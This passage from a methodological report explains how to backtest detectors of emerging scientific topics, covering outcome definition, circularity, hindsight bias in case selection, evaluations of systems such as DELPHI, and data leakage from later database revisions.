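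Prizes set a higher standard but cover few topics. Good Science Project's *Making Our Own Luck* describes how researchers grouped about 18 million biomedical papers into roughly 50,000 topics and studied the few that became acclaimed breakthroughs. According to Gracia, they evaluated their method on 21 breakthroughs associated with major prizes, and a warning pattern appeared on average more than five years before the papers that announced the discoveries. The NIH, where the team worked, now uses the method to predict breakthroughs two to twelve years ahead. Because the list contains only successes, it can give a rough estimate of recall but not of precision.

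Expert lists can cover more topics than prizes, but experts may disagree about where one concept ends and the next begins. *Identifying Emerging Concepts in Large Corpora* (2025) gives the example of whether the Pacific fighting in the Second World War is a separate concept from the attack on Pearl Harbor. No one can list every new concept in a field, so recall measured against an expert list is unreliable. A tester can still ask experts to judge a fixed set of candidates, preferably without showing them which ones the detector flagged.

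#### Practical use

Citations from patents and clinical documents show that research has reached people outside the laboratory. In *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019) tried to predict which discoveries would lead to clinical research, using citation by a later clinical trial or guideline as the outcome. With two years of data after publication, their system reached an accuracy of 84% and an F1 score of 0.56, according to ACT-IAC, an association of government and industry technologists. The F1 score is more informative here because most papers never receive such a citation. The system made predictions for individual papers, so scoring topics would require a further rule, such as a minimum number of cited papers per topic.

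A citation does not prove that anyone adopted the technology. Products and sales are closer to what most people mean by importance, but the data are expensive or confidential, and one product may draw on dozens of research topics. The tester also has to choose a milestone. Gracia dates the rise of research on sofosbuvir, a drug for hepatitis C, to July 2011. Gilead announced its purchase of the drug's developer 4 months after that date, researchers published the main trials after 21 months, and US regulators approved the drug after 29 months. A tester who chose the milestone after seeing these dates could make the lead time look about seven times as long by using the approval instead of the purchase announcement.

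### Circularity

A backtest is circular if the detector flags topics with a growing number of papers and a flag counts as correct when that number keeps growing. The signal and the outcome then measure the same thing at different dates. A high score shows that growth tends to continue, but not whether anyone used the technology.

How much this inflates the detector's measured accuracy depends on the outcome chosen. If the outcome is a high number of papers, success is almost automatic, since a term that appears in 200 papers this year will rarely appear in only ten next year. Continued growth is harder to predict. Suppose a topic usually has 20 papers a year but happens to have 30 in the forecast year. The detector flags the topic for growing 50%, and the return to 20 papers then counts as a fall of a third.

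Predicting growth can therefore take skill, and a growth forecast may be all that a publisher planning a new journal needs. A company deciding whether to build a factory also needs evidence of use. More measures from the same papers do not provide that evidence, because a growing topic tends to gain authors and citations along with papers. Patents, trial registers and sales records are more independent, provided the detector does not already use them. The method of Ghaemmaghami and colleagues uses patent data, so testing it against later patents would be partly circular.

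The list of successes can also introduce circularity. *BackTrend* (2026), a test of weak-signal prediction, counts a term's later rise as a success only if its growth was already measurable before the forecast date. Recall therefore excludes technologies that rose without measurable early growth.

### The three-dimensional evaluation

Liu and Porter tested their revised Emergence Score against three later outcomes: whether flagged terms stayed in use (persistence), whether more papers used them (growth), and whether new authors and organisations took them up (community). They flagged terms from papers published in 2003–2012 and followed them through 2013–2015. They did not test novelty, because a term already in use cannot be new in the later period.

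| | Non-linear programming | Nanoparticle drug delivery | Dye-sensitised solar cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2003–2012 | 2,260 | 53,957 | 8,544 |
| Papers, 2013–2015 | 965 | 38,557 | 8,080 |
| Flagged terms | 56 | 605 | 204 |
| **Persistence:** flagged terms in more papers than in 2010–2012 | 57% | 93% | 83% |
| **Growth:** change in papers per flagged term since 2010–2012 | +14% | +64% | +71% |
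| **Growth:** share of all papers with a flagged term, 2010–2012 to 2013–2015 | 40% to 37% | 77% to 82% | 69% to 73% |
| **Community:** new authors, flagged terms | 63% | 67% | 90% |
| **Community:** new authors, other terms | 42% | 41% | 68% |
| **Community:** new organisations, flagged terms | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| **Community:** new organisations, other terms | 34% | 34% | 54% |

The community figures divide the newcomers of 2013–2015 by all the authors or organisations of 2003–2012.

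Only one of the 865 flagged terms disappeared completely. This is weak evidence of skill, because each term had already appeared in at least seven papers. The flags were also so broad that, in drug delivery, more than three-quarters of all papers contained a flagged term before the test period began.

As with the original score, terms scoring below zero grew faster in non-linear programming (25%) than the flagged terms (14%). In solar cells, the flagged terms grew by 71% and the low-scoring terms by 16%. The result for drug delivery is unclear because Liu and Porter give two different figures for the same 605 flagged terms over the same years. One implies growth of 64% and the other 35%, while the low-scoring terms grew by 43%. The score therefore has a clear advantage only in solar cells.

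The community results are more consistent, with flagged terms attracting proportionally more newcomers in every field. But researchers join these communities by publishing papers that use the terms, so this is largely another measure of publication growth. All three aspects come from the same collections of papers, which can show that research on the flagged terms continued and spread, but not that it produced a useful technology. The highest-scoring term in non-linear programming was "production", which is not a technology. Liu and Porter read it as a sign that the field was becoming more applied, and they leave wider impacts outside the scope of their study.

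### The same flags scored on two outcomes

In a hypothetical backtest, a detector examines 1,000 topics in water treatment as of 2012 and flags 50. The tester scores the flags on whether each topic's share of publications at least doubles by 2015 and, separately, on whether products based on it reach annual sales of $10 million by 2022.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share doubled, reached sales target | 3 | 7 | 10 |
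| Share doubled, missed sales target | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Share did not double, reached sales target | 1 | 29 | 30 |
| Share did not double, missed sales target | 19 | 851 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector does well at predicting publication growth. Of its 50 flags, 30 are correct, a precision of 60% against a base rate of 10%. It finds 30 of the 100 growing topics. Its critical success index is 30 ÷ (30 + 20 + 70), or 25%, which equals the FUSE benchmark.

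When the outcome is sales, only four of the 50 flags are correct, so precision is 8%, against a base rate of 4%. The detector misses 36 of the 40 commercial successes, so recall is 10%. The critical success index falls to 4 ÷ (4 + 46 + 36), or just under 5%.

"Clay mesh", an invented term used earlier to illustrate trend signals, could be a typical false alarm. Researchers keep publishing new versions of it, but it clogs within weeks and no water company buys it. A typical miss might be a pump seal that sells widely but appears in few papers because its manufacturer keeps the design secret.

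Publication growth has some value as a predictor of sales here. A topic whose share of papers doubled had a 10% chance of reaching the sales target, three times the chance of other topics. But 30 of the 40 commercial successes never doubled their share. Even a detector that predicted publication growth perfectly would therefore identify commercial successes with a precision of 10% and a recall of 25%.

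Real data can show a similar gap. In Gracia's test on 125 drug molecules, an early signal that can date a topic's rise did no better than chance at separating the 16 that died from the survivors. With so few failures, though, the test could have missed a modest effect.

### Rules for writing down the outcome

The tester should settle the following points in writing before seeing any results.

1. **Start from the user's decision.** An office that controls exports might choose first sales within five years, while a funder of basic research might choose influence on other scientists.
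2. **Define the topic and its names.** List synonyms, older names and abbreviations, and decide what happens if a topic splits or merges. Gracia at first counted 11 successful topics that the detector had listed before UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, supported them. Checking the grants for other names cut the number to three.
3. **Write the outcome as a calculation.** Specify the database, the years to compare, the threshold and the minimum size, and say whether the calculation uses counts or shares.
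4. **Decide how to treat unclear cases.** Under Gracia's rule, a topic whose papers grow by half neither succeeds nor fails. Such a flag must still count as incorrect when calculating precision, or the detector will look better than it is.
5. **Use different data for the signal and the outcome.** If both have to come from publications, describe the result as a forecast of publication growth, not of importance.
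6. **List alternative versions of the outcome and report them all.** Gracia tried nine. In those that covered all 120 flags, the number of correct ones ranged from 57, with a minimum size of 200 papers, to 102, with an earlier baseline year. Across all nine, the detector found between 2.5 and 5 times as many successes as random choices from its own candidates.
7. **Date the document and lock it.** A tester can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. For a backtest, this proves only that the rule existed on that date. It cannot prove that the tester had not already looked at the outcomes, so the document should also state what the tester knew when writing it.

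## Choosing past cases without letting hindsight pick them

After defining the outcome, the tester needs past cases to score. Famous cases such as graphene, gene editing or the smartphone come to mind first, but they are a poor basis for a test, partly because people who know how a technology turned out tend to misjudge how predictable it was.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence reporting one of the outcomes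 as the true one. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four reports were false.

Students who did not know how the war between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Students who had read a false report that the Gurkhas won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among those who did not know the outcome. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

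The students also rated how much each fact in the passage mattered, on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A tester who searches old papers for early signs of graphene makes the same kind of judgment, and will probably give weight to papers that looked like hundreds of others at the time.

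In a second experiment, 80 students learned the outcome and had to answer as if they did not know it. They still overestimated what they would have known. In a third, students overestimated what other people had known.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, from 2021, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful study repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. People may also be better at setting aside what they know than Fischhoff thought. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew an outcome first gave it a probability of 59%, then lowered this to 49% when asked to judge as if they did not know the outcome. But nobody can check whether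 a tester has made the right correction for a particular technology.

### Working backwards from successes

Two American studies of the 1960s are early examples of tracing backwards. Project Hindsight, run by the Department of Defense, started from about 20 weapons systems and looked for the research behind them. TRACES, which the National Science Foundation commissioned, did the same for five innovations, including the video tape recorder and the oral contraceptive pill. Hindsight gave nearly all the credit to applied work, while TRACES gave most of it to research done with no particular use in mind. TRACES looked back about 50 years, and Hindsight mostly stopped at 20. The choice of cases and period largely determined what each study found.

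In *Searching for new breakthroughs in science*, Winnink, Tijssen and van Raan cite both among studies showing that a discovery can take many years to reach technology. Even this finding covers only discoveries that eventually reached technology, because the others have no delay to measure.

Neither study was meant to test forecasting, but many later tests of detectors have the same design. The tester lists technologies that succeeded, runs the detector on publication records from before they succeeded, and counts how many it flags. This measures recall but not precision, so a detector that flagged every topic in the database would get a perfect score.

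### DELPHI and the 20 seminal biotechnologies

Weis and Jacobson, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a much-publicised test of this kind. Their paper, *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research* (2021), presented DELPHI (Dynamic Early-warning by Learning to Predict High Impact), a machine-learning system that picks out individual papers likely to become influential.

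1. **Build a graph.** Weis and Jacobson took records from 42 life-science journals for 1980 to 2019 and linked papers, authors, institutions and other items. The graph has 7.8 million items and 201 million links.
2. **Measure each paper.** The system uses 29 features, including authorship, journal, citations and research networks, and follows them over time.
3. **Label the successes.** A paper counts as high-impact if it is in the top 5% five years after publication, ranked by what Weis and Jacobson call time-rescaled node centrality.
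4. **Train the model.** It learns which early patterns were typical of the papers that later reached the top 5%.

Centrality measures how important a paper's position in the graph is. MIT Media Lab's *Scaling Science* describes DELPHI's version as PageRank with the effect of age removed. PageRank, originally a way to rank web pages, gives a paper a high score if other high-scoring papers cite it. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so the usual correction compares each paper with others of about the same age:

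rescaled score = (paper's score − average score at that age) ÷ standard deviation at that age

If papers from one year average 5 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, a paper from that year with 8 points gets a rescaled score of 2. The top 5% of papers by DELPHI's measure account for 35% of the total impact in the graph.

#### The blinded test

Weis and Jacobson ran a blinded retrospective test on 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014, and DELPHI correctly identified 19. MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* reported instead that DELPHI had found all the pioneering papers on the list, some within a year of publication. *Algorithms predict the success of publications*, in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, also misreported the result, describing it as 19 correct verdicts in 20 on whether a paper would reach the top 5%. That accuracy would be unremarkable,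 because a system that never flagged anything would also be right for 95% of papers.

A recall of 19 in 20 is 95%, but 20 cases leave a wide margin of error. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, runs between these limits:

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p at 0.95 and n at 20, the limits are about 76% and 99%. If DELPHI had found all 20, the lower limit would be 84%. The formula also requires the 20 to be a random sample of seminal biotechnologies, and a list of landmarks is not a random sample.

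The choice of the 20 therefore matters more than the arithmetic. MIT News credits the list to experts but does not name them or explain how they chose. Blinding experts to the software's scores can stop them from favouring papers it had already scored highly, but they would still know which biotechnologies succeeded.

The choice of journals also involves hindsight. The 42 include *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and *The Lancet*, but also *Cell Stem Cell* and *Cancer Discovery*, which were founded in 2007 and 2011. Nobody could have drawn up this list in 1985. The list also omits some important work, such as the first report of the DNA repeats behind CRISPR gene editing, which appeared in the *Journal of Bacteriology* in 1987.

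A second concern is that DELPHI may have been trained on some of the papers used to test it. The 20 biotechnologies come from the same decades as its training papers. If their founding papers were in the training data, labelled as successes, then identifying them doesn't show that DELPHI could have predicted their success. Weis and Jacobson avoided this problem in a separate exercise, in which a model trained on data up to 2017 selected 50 papers from 2018. In the retrospective test, each of the 20 founding papers likewise needs to be scored by a model trained only on information available before that paper's forecast date.

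Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research* (2021) puts the number of papers analysed at almost 1.7 million. Flagging 5% of them would produce about 85,000 flags, or roughly 2,000 for each year of publications. The 19 hits don't indicate the quality of the other flags.

DELPHI's results on the wider collection are more informative. According to Times Higher Education, picking high-impact papers by their citations after two years gives about 40% false positives, and DELPHI halves this to about 20%. That 20% could be the share of DELPHI's flags that are wrong, which would make its precision 80%. It could also be the share of all ordinary papers that DELPHI wrongly flags. In that case, DELPHI would raise about 323,000 false alarms, and its precision could not exceed 21% even if it caught every high-impact paper.

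MIT News also reported that DELPHI finds more than twice as many high-impact papers as citation counts alone, including 60% of the "hidden gems" that a citation threshold would miss. The wider collection is a better test of this claim than a list of 20 landmarks, because it includes obscure papers.

#### Criticism and replies

Nature's *Frosty reception for algorithm that predicts research papers' impact* (2021) appeared within days of the DELPHI paper. Most of the critics quoted by Horizons objected to what DELPHI predicts and how funders might use it. Daniel Koch of King's College London complained that the outcome was once again based mostly on citations, so the system would optimise "scientific self-reference". Anders Sandberg of the University of Oxford cited the rule that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Others feared DELPHI would carry existing biases about gender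 and background into future funding.

Weis and Jacobson replied on the MIT Media Lab page that DELPHI should supplement expert judgement, that its broad mix of features can reveal work that citation counts miss, and that users can substitute their own definition of impact. They conceded that such a system could aggravate existing biases and needs constant checking. They also noted that before a paper has any citations, the only features available concern reputation, such as its authors and journal. Very early flags are therefore most open to the charge of bias.

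The reply about definitions only partly answers Koch. A user can choose another outcome, but the published results would not apply to it. The choice of outcome matters in one of Weis and Jacobson's own examples, the theory that amyloid protein causes Alzheimer's disease. They say it dominated research for some 20 years and, as of 2021, had led to no effective medicine. (Regulators have since approved amyloid drugs that modestly slow the disease.) The leading amyloid papers were highly central throughout, so a test like DELPHI's would have counted flagging them as a success.

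Neither the objections in Horizons nor the published replies address how the experts chose the 20 biotechnologies in the test.

### Five algorithms and eight Nobel Prizes

Winnink and colleagues came closer to a full test because they scanned a whole database. They ran five algorithms on 2,715,651 articles and letters that appeared in the Web of Science database between 1990 and 1994, to find "breakout" papers from the pattern of citations in the first two to three years. They first kept only the 10% of papers in each discipline with the most citations after two years, then looked for a distinctive pattern among them.

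They did everything twice, defining disciplines once by the database's own 251 subject categories and once by 865 clusters of papers linked by citations.

| Pattern sought | Discovery that inspired it | Flags with subject categories | Flags with citation clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many disciplines cite the paper | HIV drugs, 2000 | 1,276 | 13,477 |
| Many new researchers cite it | Graphene, 2004 | 3,544 | 3,544 |
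| Applied researchers cite a paper rooted in basic science | Introns (non-coding stretches within genes) | 264 | 60 |
| Nearly all citations come from the discoverers' own circle | Ubiquitin (a protein tag that marks other proteins for destruction), 1980 | 577 | 674 |
| The citing papers form a tight knot | Ubiquitin, 1980 | 19 | 8 |
| Any of the five | | 4,946 | 15,074 |

The totals count each paper once. Almost all of the difference between them comes from the first algorithm, which flagged ten times as many papers with clusters as with categories. A cluster gathers papers from several subject categories, so citations cross fewer boundaries between clusters. To compensate, Winnink and colleagues lowered the threshold for clusters to citations from more than eight disciplines within three years, compared with more than 24 for categories.

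Both thresholds came from a single 2000 paper on HIV drugs. The second algorithm required at least 52 additional citing first authors between the end of the first and third years, a figure taken from the 2004 graphene paper. So the algorithms searched the early 1990s for papers resembling famous ones from a decade later. Nobody in 1994 could have set these thresholds, and a threshold copied from a famous success may not suit other kinds of success.

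#### What the algorithms caught

Eight Nobel Prizes rested on work published in 1990–1994, and the algorithms flagged at least one founding paper for five of them. The algorithms flagged at most about half a percent of the database, so the same number of random picks would almost certainly have found none. The recall of five in eight is very uncertain, with a Wilson interval from 31% to 86%. The list of eight was also incomplete. Since 1985, committees have awarded only 9% to 18% of the science prizes within ten years of the discovery, depending on the field. The 2024 prize in physiology or medicine, for the discovery of microRNA published in 1993, came too late for Winnink and colleagues to count.

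The algorithms also found all 11 eligible papers from those years on *Nature*'s list of the 100 most cited papers ever. This result is weaker than it looks because very highly cited papers usually collect many of their citations early, and the algorithms looked for early citations.

If only Nobel-winning discoveries count as correct, roughly one in 1,000 flags was correct with categories and one in 3,000 with clusters. This standard understates precision because important work far outnumbers prizes. A fair estimate would need a random sample of the flags, checked against a broader outcome.

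Winnink and colleagues checked a different sample, made up of the ten most cited papers from each algorithm's list under both classifications. This gave 60 different papers, whose later citations in reviews, patents and social media they examined. Because these were the most cited papers, they cannot represent all 4,946 or 15,074 flagged papers. Every paper in the sample had also been flagged by at least one algorithm, so each algorithm's papers were compared only with papers that another algorithm had picked.

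Even so, the third algorithm, which looks for basic science that applied researchers take up quickly, did badly. Only 7% of the papers it flagged in the sample were among the top 3% for patent citations, compared with 27% of the papers it did not flag, although patents might be expected to cite such basic science often. The first algorithm did much better: 41% of the papers it flagged were in the top 3%, compared with none of those it did not flag. However, patent citations are not a fully independent check, because Winnink and colleagues had chosen their model discoveries partly for having led to patents, a link they acknowledge.

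They also state that they did not examine papers that looked like breakthroughs early on but later proved not to be, giving cold fusion as an example. Their evaluation therefore covered mainly the successes, even though they had scanned every paper.

### Scoring every topic

The surest way to keep hindsight out of case selection is to score every topic that existed in the database at the forecast date, as Klavans and colleagues did with their research communities, and to apply the same outcome rule to all of them.

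Checking every topic is practical when a computer can check the outcome, as with publication growth or citations from patents. If someone has to trace sales or interview experts about each topic, checking them all becomes impractical, and the tester can check a random sample instead.

The invented detector flagged 150 of 10,000 topics, 50 of them correctly. Experts investigate all 150 and a random sample of 500 of the 9,850 unflagged topics, and find that three topics in the sample became important. If the sample is representative, the detector missed about 59 important topics (9,850 × 3 ÷ 500), and its recall is about 46% (50 ÷ 109).

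The experts have investigated 650 topics instead of 10,000, but the recall estimate is uncertain because it depends on just three cases. The Wilson interval for three in 500 runs from 0.2% to 1.7%, which means between 20 and 172 missed topics and recall between 23% and 71%. Sampling more of the unflagged topics that scored just below the cut-off, where misses are likely to be more common, would narrow the range. The tester would then have to weight each group by its size in the full list.

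### Matched controls

Another option is to start from known successes and compare each with similar topics that did not succeed. Medical researchers use the same design when they compare people who have a disease with people of the same age and sex who do not.

The controls should match the successes at the forecast date. If a successful topic was then four years old and had 25 papers a year, suitable controls would be three to five years old and have 20 to 30 papers a year. The tester lists every topic that fits and draws the controls at random. Picking them by name would bring hindsight back, because the failures that people remember are as unusual as the successes. Polywater, a supposed new form of water, is far better known than most failed topics.

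Matching successful topics with controls of the same age and size rules out easy explanations for a detector's performance, such as a tendency to flag topics that are already large. If the detector still separates the two groups, it must be using other information.

#### A test with prize winners

In *Validating emerging topics in science and technology*, Small, Boyack and Klavans (2013) tried a version of this design, which they called reverse validation. They had identified 71 emerging topics by nominating the 25 most emergent citation clusters for each year from 2007 to 2010, and they used reverse validation to test that method.

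Small and colleagues first looked at the leading authors in the 71 topics their method had flagged. Several had won awards, including Shinya Yamanaka, who shared the 2012 Nobel Prize for turning adult cells back into stem cells. This was encouraging, but it did not show what the method had missed. To check for misses, they started from winners of two biomedical prizes, the Lasker Award and the newer Breakthrough Prize, and looked up the topics those winners had worked on.

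| | Lasker Award | Breakthrough Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Winners examined | 51 | 11 |
| Linked to a cluster with a positive emergence score | 25 | 10 |
| Linked to one of the yearly top 25 | 4 | 5 |

The gap between the prizes is probably due to timing. Many Lasker winners did their work decades before 2007, when the method began to nominate topics, while the first Breakthrough Prizes went to more recent research. A recall of four in 51 would be an unfair measure of a method that looks for topics emerging in a particular four-year period.

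Small and colleagues then compared recent winners with 11 randomly chosen authors who worked on the same topics and had similar citation counts. The winners were more often linked to emerging clusters, but the difference was not statistically significant. Small and colleagues concluded that the check neither proved nor discredited their method.

The test was unlikely to be conclusive. With 11 people in each group, even ten against five would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance level on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables. The matching may also have been too close. Emergence scores are assigned to clusters rather than people, so authors who work on the same topics as the winners will often have the same scores. Matching on age and size instead would have allowed the scores to differ. A tester should generally not match on the signal under test or on anything that nearly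 determines it.

#### From matched controls to precision

A matched test inflates precision, as any hand-picked mix with too many successes does. The tester can correct for this with the real base rate:

precision = (b × r) ÷ [b × r + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the base rate of success among topics of that age and size, r is the share of successes flagged, and f is the share of controls flagged. Suppose a detector flags 24 of 40 successes and 18 of 120 controls, so r is 60% and f is 15%. In the test, 24 of its 42 flags are correct, or 57%. If only 2% of comparable topics succeed outside the test, the formula gives a precision of about 7.5%. The detector is still useful, since its flags are correct nearly four times as often as random picks, but its precision is far below the 57% measured in the test.

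### Letting outsiders choose the cases

When a tester can use only a short list of cases, someone with no stake in the detector should choose them. The Nobel, Lasker and Breakthrough committees, for example, knew nothing of the algorithms tested on their choices. A list published before the detector existed is even better, because the developers can't have influenced it. They could still have tuned the detector to a well-known list, so they should state when they first consulted it.

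Having outsiders choose the cases does not remove the bias towards successes. Prize committees, for example, also choose with hindsight, and they favour discoveries they can credit to a few people. To include failures, the tester can ask outsiders for a selection rule instead of a list, such as taking every topic that received its first large grant in a given year, whether or not it later succeeded.

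Lists drawn up at the time offer a similar mix. *Science* publishes its choice of the year's breakthroughs each December, long before anyone can know their full consequences. The runners-up for 2008 included iron-based superconductors, the topic that Small and colleagues ranked highest. A tester who uses such lists has to follow every item on them, because dropping those that now look like poor choices would leave only the successes.

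## Rebuilding the record as it stood at the forecast date

A fair choice of cases helps little if the backtest has leakage, meaning that the detector uses information that did not exist at the forecast date. Removing every paper published after 2012 from today's database does not recreate what a user would have seen in 2012. Database owners have since added older papers they had missed, deleted others and attached new keywords, and later citations have changed how software groups the papers into topics.

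A data vintage, a copy of the database made at the forecast date, avoids most of these problems. Most testers don't have one and must work out what it would have contained.

### Papers that enter the database late

A paper enters the database after its publication date. Klavans and colleagues show how much this delay matters in Scopus. They built their first set of research communities in autumn 2013 and added papers from three later updates, the last in May 2018.

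| Publication year | Papers in the original extract | Papers after later additions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2,033,280 | 2,171,978 | 6.8% |
| 2011 | 2,159,551 | 2,314,498 | 7.2% |
| 2012 | 2,169,761 | 2,416,960 | 11.4% |

In the original extract, the number of papers grew by only 0.5% from 2011 to 2012, from 2,159,551 to 2,169,761. An analyst working in 2013 could have concluded that world science had almost stopped growing. After the additions, the growth rate for that period is 4.4%. The additions changed the 2010 to 2011 growth rate much less, raising it from 6.2% to 6.6%, because those two years were missing similar proportions of their papers. The newest year is usually the least complete, and most trend signals depend heavily on it.

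Papers added late to a database can reverse a trend. In the January 2016 update, Scopus had 2.2% fewer papers for 2014 than for 2013, but by May 2018 it had 2.4% more.

A backtest on today's database includes papers that were missing at the forecast date. Suppose a topic had 200 papers in 2011 and 210 in 2012, growth of 5%. If the original extract contained an average proportion of each year's papers, a user in 2013 would have counted about 187 and 189, growth of 1%. The backtest would measure growth of 5% instead.

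The delay is shorter in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. Gracia found that by the end of September 2025, PubMed had 97.9% of the papers it now lists for June 2025. Even so, when Gracia added later updates and reran the detector for 2025, eight of the 20 flagged topics changed rank, though the same 20 were flagged.

Late indexing also affects the data used to score forecasts. Klavans and colleagues scored their 2014 forecasts on publications from 2017, but their first set of communities contained 5% fewer papers for 2017 than for 2016. Their second set, built from a 2019 extract, contained 3% more for 2017 than for 2016. A tester should therefore wait until the outcome year is fully indexed before scoring forecasts.

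### Journals and conferences added afterwards

Some additions are old papers from sources that the database did not previously cover. *Looking Forward* (Brown, 2014), a presentation for Scopus's owner Elsevier, describes a project to add about 400,000 conference papers from 2005–2012, mainly in engineering. The project began in 2011 and was due to finish in June 2014, so it probably accounts for some of the papers missing from the original extract. Publishers also sometimes register old material in bulk with Crossref, which keeps records of papers' permanent identifiers.

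Elsevier's choice of what to add to Scopus can introduce hindsight. It chose the conferences from lists of respected events, and its criteria for accepting a journal include how often papers already in Scopus cite it. A field that flourished is more likely to have well-cited journals and respected conferences. If Elsevier then adds their back issues, that field's early years look better documented than those of a field that faded. A detector run on today's database can benefit from this difference, which did not exist at the forecast date.

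Adding a journal without its back issues creates a different problem, because its papers seem to begin suddenly. Michels and Schmoch found that the number of articles in the Web of Science grew by about 34% between 2000 and 2008, and that 17% of this growth came from older journals that the database had newly added. A user at the time would also have seen this artificial growth, so it is not leakage. A faithful reconstruction has to keep it, and a good detector has to cope with it.

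For early forecast dates, the database may not have existed yet. Scopus opened in November 2004, and Elsevier added many of the older references much later. Its page *Stay abreast of the research happening in your area* reports that it added more than 195 million references over three years, going back to 1970. A Scopus backtest for 1990 can therefore show what a detector might have found in the literature of the time, but not what a Scopus user could have seen.

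### Why publication shares only partly solve the problem

Klavans and colleagues measure a topic's growth by its share of all papers, which protects against a uniform undercount. If the database has 90% of the topic's papers and 90% of all papers, the two effects cancel out and the share is correct. If the proportions differ, the error remains:

observed share = true share × (coverage of the topic ÷ coverage of all papers)

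The example is an invented robotics topic whose researchers publish mostly at conferences. The table's coverage figures for all papers are close to the Scopus figures for 2011 and 2012, and the other numbers are invented.

| | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of all papers | 93% | 90% |
| Coverage of the topic | 90% | 75% |
| True share of all papers | 0.0100% | 0.0110% |
| Observed share of all papers | 0.0097% | 0.0092% |

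The topic's true share grew by 10%, but its observed share fell by about 5%. Someone using the database at the time would have seen the topic decline, but a backtest on the completed database shows it growing faster than the 8% that Klavans and colleagues require.

Such differences between fields are likely in Scopus. According to Elsevier's *Content Coverage Guide* (2023), its conference coverage is concentrated in engineering, computer science and parts of physics. A late batch of conference papers therefore changes the counts in those fields far more than in medicine. A tester can reduce the error by dividing the topic's paper count by the count for its field. This still fails if the topic appears mainly at conferences while the rest of the field publishes in journals.

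### Subject headings and journal names

Indexers also add new headings to old papers. Gracia found that a heading created in 2019 in MeSH, PubMed's official vocabulary, is attached to papers from as early as 2006. Of the records that carry this heading, 931 were ones PubMed had finished processing before 2018. A detector that counts papers under the heading as of 2010 is using a category created nine years later.

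The existence of a MeSH heading today suggests that its topic became established, so a candidate list made from current headings includes many such topics and few that disappeared. The same caution applies to Scopus, where indexers assign terms from several vocabularies, including MeSH.

Indexing methods can also change. Around 2022, PubMed moved from human to automated assignment of MeSH headings, so a jump in the use of a heading at that time may reflect the new method rather than a change in research.

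Databases also revise their journal records. In 2026, OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works, merged 27,728 duplicate records of journals and other sources in two weeks. Some journals had been listed two or three times under translated or former names. Any signal that counts the journals publishing on a topic will be lower for some past years than before the merger.

### Clusters built with later citations

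A cluster can leak information from after the forecast date even if every paper in it was published earlier. Suppose three papers from 2010 describe a new material. In 2010, a clustering algorithm would put them among 200 other papers on ceramics. By 2018, hundreds of papers have cited the three together, so the algorithm gives them their own cluster. A backtest that uses the 2018 clusters with a 2010 forecast date gives the detector a separate topic that is about to grow, even though clustering the 2010 data would not have separated it from other ceramics research.

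Klavans and colleagues measured how much their clusters depend on later citations. Their second model, built from papers published up to 2018, placed the papers from 2010 using 69 million references to other papers and 39 million citations from later ones, with the later papers supplying more than a third of the links. The researchers estimate that accumulating citations would move less than 1% of papers to a different cluster each year. That is reassuring for large, settled topics, but the papers that move are probably concentrated in the new subjects that a detector is meant to find.

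#### Relative year

To keep track of this problem, Klavans and colleagues give each forecast a relative year:

relative year = forecast year − last year of papers used to build the clusters

Their first model used papers up to 2012, so a 2014 forecast has a relative year of +2 and a 2011 forecast has one of −1. Later citations helped determine which papers belonged together in negative years but not in positive years, when new papers were added to existing communities.

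The results changed around the date when the clusters were built. In relative years −3 and earlier, at least 5% of all communities met the growth condition. In the first model, this share fell sharply at −2 and stayed low afterwards. The share stayed roughly constant among communities with at least 20 papers, so the change came from smaller ones.

Klavans and colleagues suggest two explanations. The algorithm may be unable to detect a small community that has existed for only a year or two. New papers may also tend to join large communities, which leaves small ones little chance to grow. They could not establish why forecast accuracy also dipped between −2 and 0.

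Some of the leaked clusters were also less coherent. For 2014, two of the second model's ten highest-scoring computing topics, at a relative year of −4, had no clear theme. All ten from the first model, at +2, had specific subjects, such as software-defined networks. Klavans and colleagues therefore trust forecasts with positive relative years more, although the two models also used different clustering algorithms.

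With a positive relative year, new subjects have to go into old communities, so the test cannot show whether the detector would have identified them as new. Relative year also does not correct for late indexing, and the counts behind the 2014 forecasts include papers that were added to Scopus as late as 2018.

#### The same problem in a working system

The Map of Science, a tool from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, groups papers into nearly 92,000 clusters and predicts which will grow fastest. ETO's *Documentation* states that its staff last rebuilt the clusters in 2025. About once a month, they add each new paper to the cluster it cites most, without creating new clusters. Current forecasts therefore use clusters formed without citations from after the forecast date.

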